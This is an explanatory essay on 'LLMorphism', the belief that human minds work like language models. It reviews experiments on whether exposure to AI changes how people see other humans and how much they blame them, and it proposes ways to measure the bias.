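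Other metaphors can also compete with the LLM comparison. A person who thinks of the mind as a garden to tend or a muscle to exercise already has different expectations of it, and can find the LLM comparison amusing without giving them up. Capraro thinks that people who believe in a non-material soul, or in a unique human essence, are likely to reject the comparison outright. They could do so without knowing anything about LLMs, so their rejection is not evidence about whether the comparison is accurate.

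Capraro also suggests that care work makes the differences between people and language models hard to forget. A nurse may hear a patient say he is fine and see from his face that he isn't. Therapists and teachers of young children also rely on much that people don't say aloud. Capraro thinks training in the humanities could have a similar effect because it attends to lived experience. But if carers do turn out to be less LLMorphic, the job may not be the reason, since people who are already less LLMorphic may be more likely to choose it. Some care work might even have the opposite effect. A nurse who looks after people with dementia may hear fluent talk that doesn't match the facts and be reminded of a chatbot.

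The effect of technical knowledge is the hardest to predict. Capraro thinks that people who use LLMs more might be more inclined to LLMorphism, but that those who understand them better might be less so because they can see where the comparison fails. The reader with the chains of thought had learned some of the technical vocabulary and was *more* tempted to apply it to the brain. Perhaps a little knowledge encourages LLMorphism most, because it gives people a mechanism to apply to the mind without the details that would show where it doesn't fit. Even a lot of knowledge may not prevent it, since Hinton knows more about neural networks than almost anyone and thinks we understand language much as LLMs do.

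## Does meeting AI change how people see other people?

In several experiments, psychologists have shown people a robot, or had them read about AI, and then asked them about human beings. None of these experiments measured LLMorphism. Participants judged, for example, how human a stranger seemed or which traits are essential to being human, and they could change their answers without forming any view on whether people think like LLMs. Capraro had no data on LLMorphism when he named it in May 2026, and no study since appears to have measured it. These experiments are the nearest evidence available because they test whether thinking about a machine can change what people think of one another.

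### Dancing robots and customer service

In *AI-induced dehumanization*, Kim and McGill (2024) tested whether people see less humanity in others after seeing more of it in a machine. They recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and preregistered every study by recording their plans in advance.

In Study 1, 195 people watched a short video of Atlas, a two-legged robot, either dancing to music or doing parkour. Those who saw it dance credited it with more of a mind than those who saw it do parkour. They were also more willing to replace factory workers' meals with shakes, house employees in tiny capsule rooms and make warehouse staff wear wristbands that track their movements. Their average support for these ideas was 3.04 on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.64 in the parkour group.

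Study 2 used the same videos with 451 people, who then rated human beings in general on statements such as "He/she would be mechanical and cold, like a robot". Higher scores mean more dehumanisation. Half of the participants had also read that Atlas could see infrared, ultraviolet, X-rays and heat.

| Robot's senses | Dancing robot | Parkour robot |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.32 | 2.99 |
| Superhuman | 2.83 | 3.16 |

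When the robot had ordinary senses, people who saw it dance dehumanised others more than people who saw the parkour, but less when it had superhuman senses.

Kim and McGill explain this reversal by assimilation and contrast. In assimilation, people's judgement of a whole category moves towards an example they have just thought about, as often happens. After thinking about a politician involved in a scandal, for instance, they trust politicians in general less. Contrast occurs when the example is too extreme to seem typical, so people use it as a standard of comparison and their judgement moves away from it. In one experiment, people rated themselves as more athletic after comparing themselves with the racing driver Niki Lauda, and as less athletic after comparing themselves with Michael Jordan. On this account, a dancing robot seems close enough to a person to affect what people think of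 humans, whereas a robot with X-ray vision seems to belong to a different class.

Study 4 measured assimilation more directly. Its 280 participants read an article about AI that ended by saying either that AI responds to emotions with remarkable empathy or that it only simulates empathy. They then rated AI and a random stranger on a scale from 0, a "pure object with no intelligence at all", to 100, a "fully developed, mentally and emotionally mature human". On average, those who read about empathetic AI rated AI higher than the other group did (40.9 against 26.6) and the stranger lower (77.8 against 83.4).

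Participants also read about harsh working conditions in Amazon's warehouses, then chose between an Amazon and a Costco gift card to receive if they won a prize draw. Among those who had read about empathetic AI, 65% chose Amazon, compared with 52% of the others.

In Study 5, Kim and McGill told 331 people about one company's virtual assistant for customer service. Some read that it adapted its tone to the customer's emotions, and others read that it summarized the customer's details for a human operator. Those who read about the emotionally skilled assistant rated a human operator at 83.7 out of 100, compared with 88.3 in the other group. They were also less likely to donate a 25-cent bonus to support the mental health of customer service staff (37% compared with 50%).

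### How strong is the evidence for assimilation?

Assimilation sounds like averaging, but plain averaging would give the wrong result in Study 4. Suppose people start by rating a stranger at 90 and then mix in some of their rating of AI:

new rating = (1 − *w*) × 90 + *w* × rating of AI

Here *w* is the weight given to AI. To match the stranger's actual ratings, *w* must be about 0.25 for people who read about empathetic AI and about 0.10 for the others. If *w* had been the same in both groups, the first group would have rated the stranger higher, because they rated AI higher. So assimilation can explain the result only if AI gets more weight when it seems more human, which is what Kim and McGill propose. The starting value of 90 is made up, but the conclusion doesn't depend on it. This also implies that the effect should eventually shrink as AI seems more human, because an AI that people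 rated as fully human could not lower their view of humans.

A bigger problem is that every group in the five main studies saw or read about some kind of AI. Without a group that had thought about something else, we can't tell whether empathetic AI lowered people's view of the stranger or the other article raised it. The other article described AI as lacking human empathy and intuition. That contrast might well make a stranger seem more human, which could explain some of the 5.7-point gap.

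The wording of the scale allows another explanation. Its top end is a mentally and emotionally *mature* human, so a rating of 78 may mean that the average stranger isn't very mature. A stranger could also look less mature when compared with a machine that has remarkable empathy. Kim and McGill argue against this sort of explanation because superhuman abilities reduced dehumanisation in Study 2. But comparison with an ability like X-ray vision wouldn't make people look emotionally immature, and they did not test an AI with superhuman empathy.

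The differences are also small. If we picked one person at random from each group in Study 4, the one who had read about empathetic AI would give the stranger the lower rating about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if the article made no difference. The main comparisons of human ratings and choices in Studies 4 and 5 have p-values between 0.015 and 0.036. Results that pass the usual threshold of 0.05 by so little often shrink when someone repeats the experiment. Still, Kim and McGill found a similar pattern with robots, articles and a virtual assistant, which makes it less likely that the whole effect is due to chance.

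The effects on behaviour are larger, but changes in perceived humanness seem to explain little of them. In Study 5, the emotionally skilled assistant changed the log-odds of donating by 0.54. Kim and McGill estimated that only about 0.03 of this came from their proposed mechanism, in which the assistant seems more human and the operator therefore seems less so. The two figures are not strictly comparable, and a noisy scale could hide part of the mechanism's effect. But a simpler explanation for some of the difference in donations may be that the other description mentioned a human operator, which could have reminded people whom the money was for.

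### Is clever or fluent output enough?

Kim and McGill's Study 3 fits poorly with a simple account of LLMorphism, in which people see a machine do something clever with words and think less of human minds as a result. In the study, 651 people each read about one of three fictional AI services. EmpathicMind offered therapy by text or voice and responded to subtle emotions. InsightMind diagnosed illnesses and planned treatment from medical scans and records of patients' conversations with doctors. Mind Pre-check, the comparison, summarised survey answers before therapy.

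Participants rated each service's agency (the capacity to think and act) and experience (the capacity to feel). They then rated people in general on the dehumanisation scale from Study 2.

| Service | Agency | Experience | Dehumanisation of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| EmpathicMind | 4.05 | 2.13 | 3.12 |
| InsightMind | 3.81 | 1.55 | 2.92 |
| Mind Pre-check | 3.36 | 1.44 | 2.86 |

Only EmpathicMind raised dehumanisation. People thought InsightMind was cleverer than Mind Pre-check, but they didn't dehumanise others more after reading about it. The effect apparently depended on whether the machine seemed able to feel, not on cleverness alone, even though people rated EmpathicMind's ability to feel at only about 2 out of 7.

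But Study 3 did not test fluency by itself, because EmpathicMind differed from InsightMind in both empathy and being the only service that held conversations. A fairer test would compare two equally fluent chatbots, one warm and one matter-of-fact, with a system that doesn't use language. Participants also read only a description of each service and never saw anything it wrote. In Study 1, a robot that danced without speaking changed people's answers about workers, so language doesn't seem to be necessary for the effect.

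Kim and McGill's result also fits poorly with one route to LLMorphism, in which someone who is sure that LLMs talk without a mind concludes that people do the same. In their experiments, dehumanisation was associated with attributing more of a mind to the machine. If beliefs about how people think follow the same pattern, someone who dismisses a chatbot as a text predictor should be less likely to become LLMorphic than someone who finds it caring.

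### Changing what counts as human

Assimilation and contrast are about how human other people seem. People might also respond to AI by changing their idea of what makes someone human.

Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin tested this in five studies with 5,111 people. According to their summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, they first identified which human traits people thought AI shared, such as logic, memory and language, and which they thought were distinctively human, such as humour, personality and having beliefs. In the experiments, some participants then read an article about advances in AI, while others read about another topic, such as trees, or read nothing. Those who read about AI rated the distinctively human traits as more essential to being human, but did not rate the shared traits as less essential.

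This design avoids one weakness of Kim and McGill's because it compares people who had read about AI with people who hadn't. The result is also some evidence against a general shift toward LLMorphism. People who had just read that machines were catching up put more weight on beliefs, desires and relationships, which LLMorphism tends to leave out. They already saw language as something AI could do, so this belief alone did not make them see humans as mere producers of language.

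But the traits people call essential may not show how they think minds work. Someone could say that having beliefs is essential to being human and also think that people form them by repeating likely phrases. Santoro and Monin collected their data in the months before ChatGPT became widely known, and they ask whether people who now use such tools routinely still react this way.

Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Our tools redefine what it means to be us*, found what looks like the opposite pattern. They ran three experiments with 920 Chinese participants recruited online. In the first, some people read that robots had reached a remarkable level of agency, with ChatGPT and the Chinese chatbot Ernie Bot as examples. Others read that robots were still primitive, like the Roomba vacuum cleaner, and a third group read nothing. All then rated abilities such as planning, communication and thought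 on a scale from 1 ("more essential for robots") to 7 ("more essential for humans"). The average rating was 4.65 among those who read about ChatGPT, 5.20 among those who read about the Roomba and 5.01 among those who read nothing.

The second experiment found a similar drop for agency, from 5.27 to 4.85, but hardly any change for experience, such as having emotions and desires. People who read about advanced robots also agreed more strongly that the line between humans and machines was blurring. Xu and colleagues explain the drop by social identity theory, which holds that people like their own groups to be distinct. If outsiders begin to match a group on one trait, members can keep the group distinct by deciding that the trait was never so important. They quote a saying that sets humans apart in this way: "machines only have a chip-core, and humans have a heart".

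Santoro and Monin found that AI made distinctively human traits seem more essential but didn't change how people saw traits shared with AI. Xu and colleagues found that it made a shared trait seem less essential, with no change in the distinctive ones. Differences between the studies can explain this. In Xu and colleagues' second experiment, experience already averaged over 6 out of 7, so it had little room to rise. Both groups in that experiment had also read about robots, which may have made feelings seem important to everyone. Xu and colleagues add that earlier studies asked about abilities that people have long associated with machines, such as calculation.

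A more serious difficulty is that the scale measures whether an ability is more essential for humans or for robots, so an answer can move towards the middle because someone's view of robots has changed. A person who learns that ChatGPT plans well might decide that planning is essential to both, and still think it just as important for humans as before. Every average also stayed above the midpoint of 4, so participants still thought agency was more essential for humans.

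The third experiment is the closest to the reversed inference. One group of participants read that robots' behaviour was enough to show that they had agency like ours. The other group read that it was not enough, because the mechanisms behind the behaviour were fundamentally different, which is close to Capraro's own objection to LLMorphism. On a seven-point scale, the second group gave agency an average of 4.84, against 4.63 in the first. Capraro expects that reminding people how humans and LLMs differ will make LLMorphism less appealing, and this result mildly supports him. But the difference is only a fifth of a point, and nobody asked the participants how they thought *people* produce their behaviour.

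*Large language models have divergent effects on self-perceptions of mind* (2024) describes an experiment that used real LLM responses instead of an article about AI. Before and after seeing the responses, participants rated their own agency and experience and how uniquely human these qualities are. Afterwards, they rated themselves higher on both but thought the qualities were less uniquely human. Jacobs reports the same finding in *Artificial minds and real beliefs*, a 2025 thesis covering eleven experiments.

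People can evidently see a machine as more like themselves without seeing themselves as less human. This result fits Kim and McGill's earlier suggestion that people might defend their own humanity more strongly than other people's. It is weak evidence, though, because comparing answers before and after can't separate the effect of the LLM from that of answering the same questions twice.

### What these reactions would mean for LLMorphism

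The same person could show assimilation, contrast and a changed idea of humanity. After a comforting talk with a chatbot, she may be a little colder to the human operator who takes over. The next day, she may watch the chatbot summarise a 500-page contract in a few seconds and feel that people are nothing like it. Later, she may tell a friend that cleverness was never what made people special.

If assimilation affects beliefs about how people think as well as ratings of how human they are, LLMorphism should be most common among people who find chatbots warm and relatable. It should also depend on which feature of the LLM they are thinking about. A user who thinks of a chatbot as a companion might come to see people as a bit more artificial, but would have no particular reason to believe that people think by predicting the next word.

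A contrast effect should weaken LLMorphism as models' abilities become more obviously superhuman. Models now solve mathematics problems that hardly anyone can, and by the logic of Study 2 this could make people seem *more* distinct from machines. But most users don't ask chatbots for research mathematics. Someone who wants help with an awkward email sees a machine doing what a friend might do, and assimilation is more likely in that case.

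People who change their idea of what makes us human could accept a weak version of LLMorphism while rejecting the strong one. If someone decides that feelings and relationships make us human, she can concede that people talk much as LLMs do, because talking no longer seems so important. She would then hold an LLMorphic belief about language without thinking any less of people. Researchers who asked her only how human she thinks people are would miss that belief, and if they asked only about language, they might wrongly conclude that she has a low opinion of people.

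### Longer contact with chatbots

Most of these experiments lasted minutes and relied on videos or articles. Kim and McGill say only that brief exposure changed attitudes "at least transiently". Years of talking to chatbots might strengthen such an effect, or people might get used to chatbots and stop comparing themselves with them.

Longer trials with real chatbots have mostly measured other things. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 people to either chat with a companion chatbot or play word games for ten minutes a day over three weeks. Overall, the chatbot had no significant effect on people's social health or relationships. Those who saw it as more humanlike reported that it affected their relationships more, which loosely resembles Kim and McGill's finding that effects are associated with seeing a mind in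 the machine. But people who wanted company were also more likely to see the chatbot as humanlike, and they may differ from other users in ways that explain both results.

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 625 active ChatGPT users give up AI assistants for either two weeks or a single day. The two-week group became somewhat less lonely and met more people in person, partly because they asked others for help with tasks they would otherwise have given to the AI. Of the participants, 84.4% used AI most often for productivity, so the effect doesn't seem to depend on treating a chatbot as a friend.

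Zhao and colleagues report effects on social life, not on views of the human mind. But their result suggests a way LLMs could change those views without any inference from fluent language. Someone who asks a chatbot for help instead of a colleague may miss reminders of what people are like, such as hearing that the colleague is worried about his daughter or that he learned the answer by getting it badly wrong last year. If researchers find that heavy users see people differently, they will need to check whether the cause is the users' beliefs about LLMs or how little time the users spend with people.

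A randomised trial at the University of Oxford, scheduled to run from January to December 2026, comes closest to testing this question. The Oxford Internet Institute's *The Social Effects of AI Interaction* describes a plan to follow people for several months to see how different kinds of LLM use affect their perceptions and expectations of others. The researchers also want to know whether any changes lead people to help or harm others more, and whether a chatbot's apparent gender affects what users believe about women and men. The researchers had published no results by early December.

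One of its hypotheses is that people will seem less capable and less valuable next to LLMs that are knowledgeable, efficient and good at handling emotions. This would also be a contrast effect, but less flattering than the one in Study 2, where a superhuman robot made people seem more human. Both effects could occur together. A user might come to see people as slow and poorly informed compared with a chatbot, and therefore conclude that people don't think the way it does.

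## How could the bias be measured, and what would it change?

Measuring LLMorphism requires asking people how they believe human thought works, so Capraro proposes developing a questionnaire. He suspects that LLMorphism is a cluster of related beliefs, so someone might hold one and reject the rest.

### Four beliefs to ask about

Capraro suggests starting with four beliefs, each of which exaggerates something psychologists have found or seriously proposed. He has not written any questions, so the statements below are examples that participants could rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

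| Belief | What it exaggerates | Sample item |
|---|---|---|
| Thought and speech are next-token prediction | People anticipate upcoming words when they listen and read | "When people talk, all they are doing is predicting the next word." |
| Learning is picking up statistical patterns, and creativity is recombination | People do learn from such patterns, and many new ideas combine old ones | "A new idea is never more than a mixture of things the person has already come across." |
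| Explanations of oneself are after-the-fact stories | People often have little insight into what caused their judgements | "The reasons people give for their actions are stories they make up afterwards." |
| Reasoning aims at plausibility instead of truth | People often reason towards what they want to believe, or to win an argument | "People reason to find something that sounds right, whether or not it is true." |

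One finding behind these beliefs comes from a 2005 study in which Petter Johansson and colleagues asked people to pick the more attractive of two photographed faces, then secretly handed them the other photograph. People usually didn't notice, and many gave reasons for choosing the face they had rejected. But they were choosing quickly between strangers' faces, so the result may not apply to decisions such as whether to leave a husband. The fourth item also leaves out the limits of motivated reasoning. Ziva Kunda concluded in 1990 that people lean towards the conclusions they want, but only as far as they can find reasons that might convince a neutral observer.

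Someone can agree with these items without being biased. A psychologist who has spent years on experiments like Johansson's might give the third item a 6, and so might someone who got the idea from a chatbot. Small changes in wording also matter. If the item said that people *sometimes* make up their reasons afterwards, nearly everyone ought to agree. Researchers could ask about "some", "most" and "all" cases to find out how far each person takes the belief, and then ask whether they would still hold it if LLMs worked differently.

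A new questionnaire might also measure a familiar attitude, such as cynicism, instead of LLMorphism. Only the first belief is specific to LLMs, so a person with a low opinion of human honesty could score highly without ever having used one. Researchers would need to include questions about cynicism and about whether the mind is like a computer, and check that LLMorphism scores don't just duplicate the answers. They should also check whether people who hold one of the four beliefs tend to hold the others. If they don't, a single average score would be misleading.

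### An experiment on fluency and mechanism

An experiment could reveal a bias by testing whether people change their beliefs about human thought in response to something that is clearly not evidence about it. Capraro suggests only that researchers could vary people's exposure to LLMs and then measure their beliefs, so the details here go beyond his proposal.

Suppose researchers have 1,400 people chat with the same LLM. They instruct it to write to half of them naturally, as a friend would, and to the other half stiffly, in numbered statements. They tell everyone that the designers chose the style and that the program works the same way whatever its style.

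The researchers would also vary what they tell participants about how the program works. They would tell half of each group that it writes one word at a time by predicting the next word, and the other half that it starts with a rough version of the whole reply and improves it over several passes. Both descriptions are believable because most LLMs write word by word, but some language models refine a whole passage. The researchers would correct the false description at the end.

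Participants then rate two statements about human beings from 1 to 7. One is that people choose each word by predicting it from the words before, and the other is that people start with a rough version of the whole message and refine it. Subtracting the second rating from the first gives each person a score, and comparing the groups gives a measure of how far the description of the chatbot carried over to people:

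transfer = average score after the word-by-word description − average score after the rough-version description

If transfer is zero, what participants learned about the chatbot did not affect their beliefs about people. The researchers would calculate transfer separately for the stiff chatbot and the natural one. They would also ask participants to describe in their own words how they came up with something they said that day, and count the terms borrowed from the description of the chatbot. The numbers in this table are invented to show the patterns to look for.

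| Explanation | Transfer, stiff chatbot | Transfer, natural chatbot | Borrowed terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed inference | 0.1 | 0.7 | May increase |
| Borrowed vocabulary only | 0 | 0 | Increase |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | No change |

The reversed inference predicts more transfer from the natural chatbot, because its human-like replies make people think it works as they do. Participants know that the style is only a setting, so it gives them no reason to change their view of human speech, and changing their view because of it would be a mistake regardless of how people really talk.

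Transfer might also be the same for both styles, say 0.5. Participants would then be applying the chatbot's mechanism to people, but not because the chatbot sounds human. They might be drawing an ordinary analogy, or guessing what the researchers want to hear.

The experiment could easily fail, because descriptions of LLMs don't always change how people see them. Stone (2025), in *Theory of Mind about Large Language Models*, varied whether news stories described LLMs in human or computational terms, and this made no difference to the mental capacities that 529 people attributed to LLMs. The researchers would therefore need to check that participants remembered how the chatbot was supposed to work and noticed how human it sounded. Telling everyone that the style is only a setting might also discourage the mistake the researchers are looking for, so they could add a group that isn't told this.

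The test requires many participants because it compares two differences. If people's scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, the gap between 0.1 and 0.7 is 0.3 standard deviations. Researchers would need about 350 people in each of the four groups for an 80% chance of detecting it, four times the total needed to detect a difference of the same size between two groups. A null result from a small study would therefore be only weak evidence that there is no effect.

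### What might follow from the belief

Capraro hypothesizes that LLMorphism could affect work, expertise, responsibility, healthcare and standards of evidence. To test each hypothesis, researchers need an outcome they can measure.

Capraro expects LLMorphism to make workers seem more replaceable. Organisations often judge employees by their reports, code or other output, and a manager who thinks staff simply generate such output may think replacing them makes sense even if it saves no money. Researchers could tell managers that an LLM writes reports as good as an employee's for the same cost, then ask whether they would keep the employee and what they would lose by switching. Keeping the cost equal removes the usual reason to automate. If Capraro is right, managers with higher LLMorphism scores should choose the LLM more often and expect to lose less by switching.

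People may also mistake fluency for expertise. Lawyers show their skill in arguments and doctors in diagnoses, but both also depend on know-how that is hard to put into words and on having to answer for mistakes. To test whether people make this error, researchers could give participants polished advice from one adviser and halting advice from another, and tell them how often each adviser had been right. LLMorphic participants should give more weight to polished delivery and less to past accuracy. Researchers could also ask teachers to grade a fluent essay after watching its author fail to explain it.

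In healthcare, Capraro worries that clinicians will pay too much attention to what patients say and too little to how they look and sound. He thinks a clinician might underestimate how ill an articulate patient is, or misread a patient who is anxious or speaking a second language. Researchers could test this by having clinicians judge how urgently a patient needs care, first from a transcript and then from a video in which the patient speaks clearly but struggles for breath. If he is right, clinicians who are more LLMorphic should change their judgement less after seeing the video.

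One prediction is that people will accept claims that sound plausible without asking what justifies them, a condition Capraro and his colleagues call "epistemia". Researchers could measure this by recording how often participants open the source of a well-written claim before accepting it, and how much confidence they lose in the claim when the source does not support it.

A correlation between LLMorphism and any of these outcomes would not show which caused the other. For example, a manager who has already decided to cut staff may find it comforting to think of employees as text generators. If researchers find a way to change people's beliefs about human thought, they can randomly assign people to receive it and see whether the outcomes change too.

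### Does a mechanical explanation reduce blame?

Capraro also predicts that people will seem less like agents responsible for what they do. He accepts that an action can have a mechanical explanation and still be someone's fault, but he worries that people will stop asking what someone intended or should have known, and will talk only about inputs and outputs.

Psychologists have tested a similar idea using explanations from neuroscience. In *Free Will and Punishment* (Shariff, Greene and colleagues, 2014), 88 students read either two articles about brain research or two about nuclear power and headache remedies. The brain articles suggested that human action has mechanical causes, but didn't mention free will. The students then read about a man who had beaten someone to death. He would receive a treatment that was almost certain to reform him, so any prison term after it would be purely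 for punishment. Students who had read about the brain blamed him less (5.48 against 6.03 out of 7) and recommended shorter sentences.

Shariff and colleagues also found that students recommended shorter sentences at the end of a ten-week neuroscience course than at the start. Geography students' recommendations fell by about half as much, not a significant change. But the difference between the two courses wasn't significant either, so this is poor evidence that studying the brain had any effect. These figures come from the version first published online, and the journal later issued a correction.

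Larger experiments by Monroe, Brady and Malle (2016), in *This Isn't the Free Will Worth Looking For*, found no such effect on blame. In these experiments, 1,080 people rewrote 15 statements in their own words. Some rewrote neutral facts, and others rewrote claims such as that brain activity determines all behaviour. Those claims lowered average agreement with "I have free will" from 83 to 67 out of 100, but did not significantly change how much people stole from a stranger in a game, or how much they blamed or punished somebody else for stealing.

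In a second study, 275 people at a public beach judged someone's bad behaviour. Some had first read one of six challenges to free will, including one about brain scanning and another about a supercomputer. None of the challenges changed how much people blamed the person. But with about 34 people per group, the study could have missed a small effect.

Monroe and colleagues think that people care whether the person they are judging had a choice, and hardly consider whether free will exists in general. In their third study, students watched a video of a woman taking $10 from her partner in a game. They blamed her much more when she had chosen to take it than when a die roll had determined that she would. This supports the explanation, but the comparison is crude because the die roll removed her choice entirely, while a person whose decision is explained by her brain activity still makes that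 decision.

*Manipulating Belief in Free Will and Its Downstream Consequences* (Genschow, Cracco and colleagues, 2022) combined 145 experiments, 95 of them unpublished. On average, arguments against free will lowered belief in it by 0.29 standard deviations. In the nine experiments on punishment, the average reduction in punishment was 0.15 standard deviations, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a reduction of 0.36 to an increase of 0.07. Larger studies tended to find no effect. Genschow and colleagues concluded that there was no clear evidence for or against effects on attitudes and behaviour.

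Any effect that works by changing belief in free will is probably very small. In a survey of 244 Americans, Shariff and colleagues found that people whose belief in free will was one standard deviation stronger supported retribution about 0.24 standard deviations more. Even if the belief causes all of that difference, weakening it by 0.29 standard deviations would reduce support for retribution by 0.29 × 0.24, or about 0.07 standard deviations. A study would need more than 6,000 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting this. The 88 students' sentences differed by 0.45 standard deviations, so either chance exaggerated the effect or the articles influenced the sentences in some other way.

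In a related 2008 study, Kathleen Vohs and Jonathan Schooler reported that people cheated more after reading a passage arguing against free will. FORRT's *The Value of Believing in Free Will*, an entry in a database of replications, lists three attempts to replicate the result, all of which failed.

People's judgments of responsibility may depend more on the kind of mechanism described than on whether there is one. The philosopher Eddy Nahmias, in *Is Free Will an Illusion?*, describes a 2007 study in which he and two colleagues asked participants about people whose decisions all had earlier causes. Most participants thought such people could still be responsible when the description mentioned thoughts and desires, but most thought it threatened their responsibility when it mentioned only brain processes and chemistry. FORRT's *Free Will, Moral Responsibility, and Mechanism* lists one replication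 of the study, which succeeded.

Nahmias thinks people stop holding someone responsible when they believe the person's desires and decisions were "bypassed", meaning that they made no difference to what the person did. How scientists present a finding can affect whether people interpret it that way. In a pilot study, Nahmias had 152 people read about an imaginary experiment that used brain scans to predict which course students would choose. When the headline and quotations presented free will as an illusion, 63% thought the experiment was evidence against free will, compared with 16% when they were about how free will works.

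People could also interpret next-word prediction in either way. If they were told that a salesman's lie was the most probable continuation of the conversation, one person might conclude that his motives had nothing to do with it. Another might reply that the lie was so probable because he wanted the customer's money.

Researchers could test this by explaining the same lie to participants in terms of the salesman's wishes, his brain chemistry or next-word prediction. They would ask participants how much he is to blame, and whether he would have said something else if he had wanted to be honest. If Nahmias is right about bypassing, the explanation by next-word prediction should reduce blame mainly among participants who answer no to the second question.

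People might also come to see the salesman as less of an agent while blaming him just as much. In 2017 Genschow and two colleagues reported that weakening belief in free will made people less inclined to explain others' behaviour by what those people are like. FORRT's *Belief in free will affects causal attributions when judging others' behavior* reports that this result held up in a 2024 replication. So it would be worth asking participants why the salesman lied and counting how many mention anything he wanted or knew.
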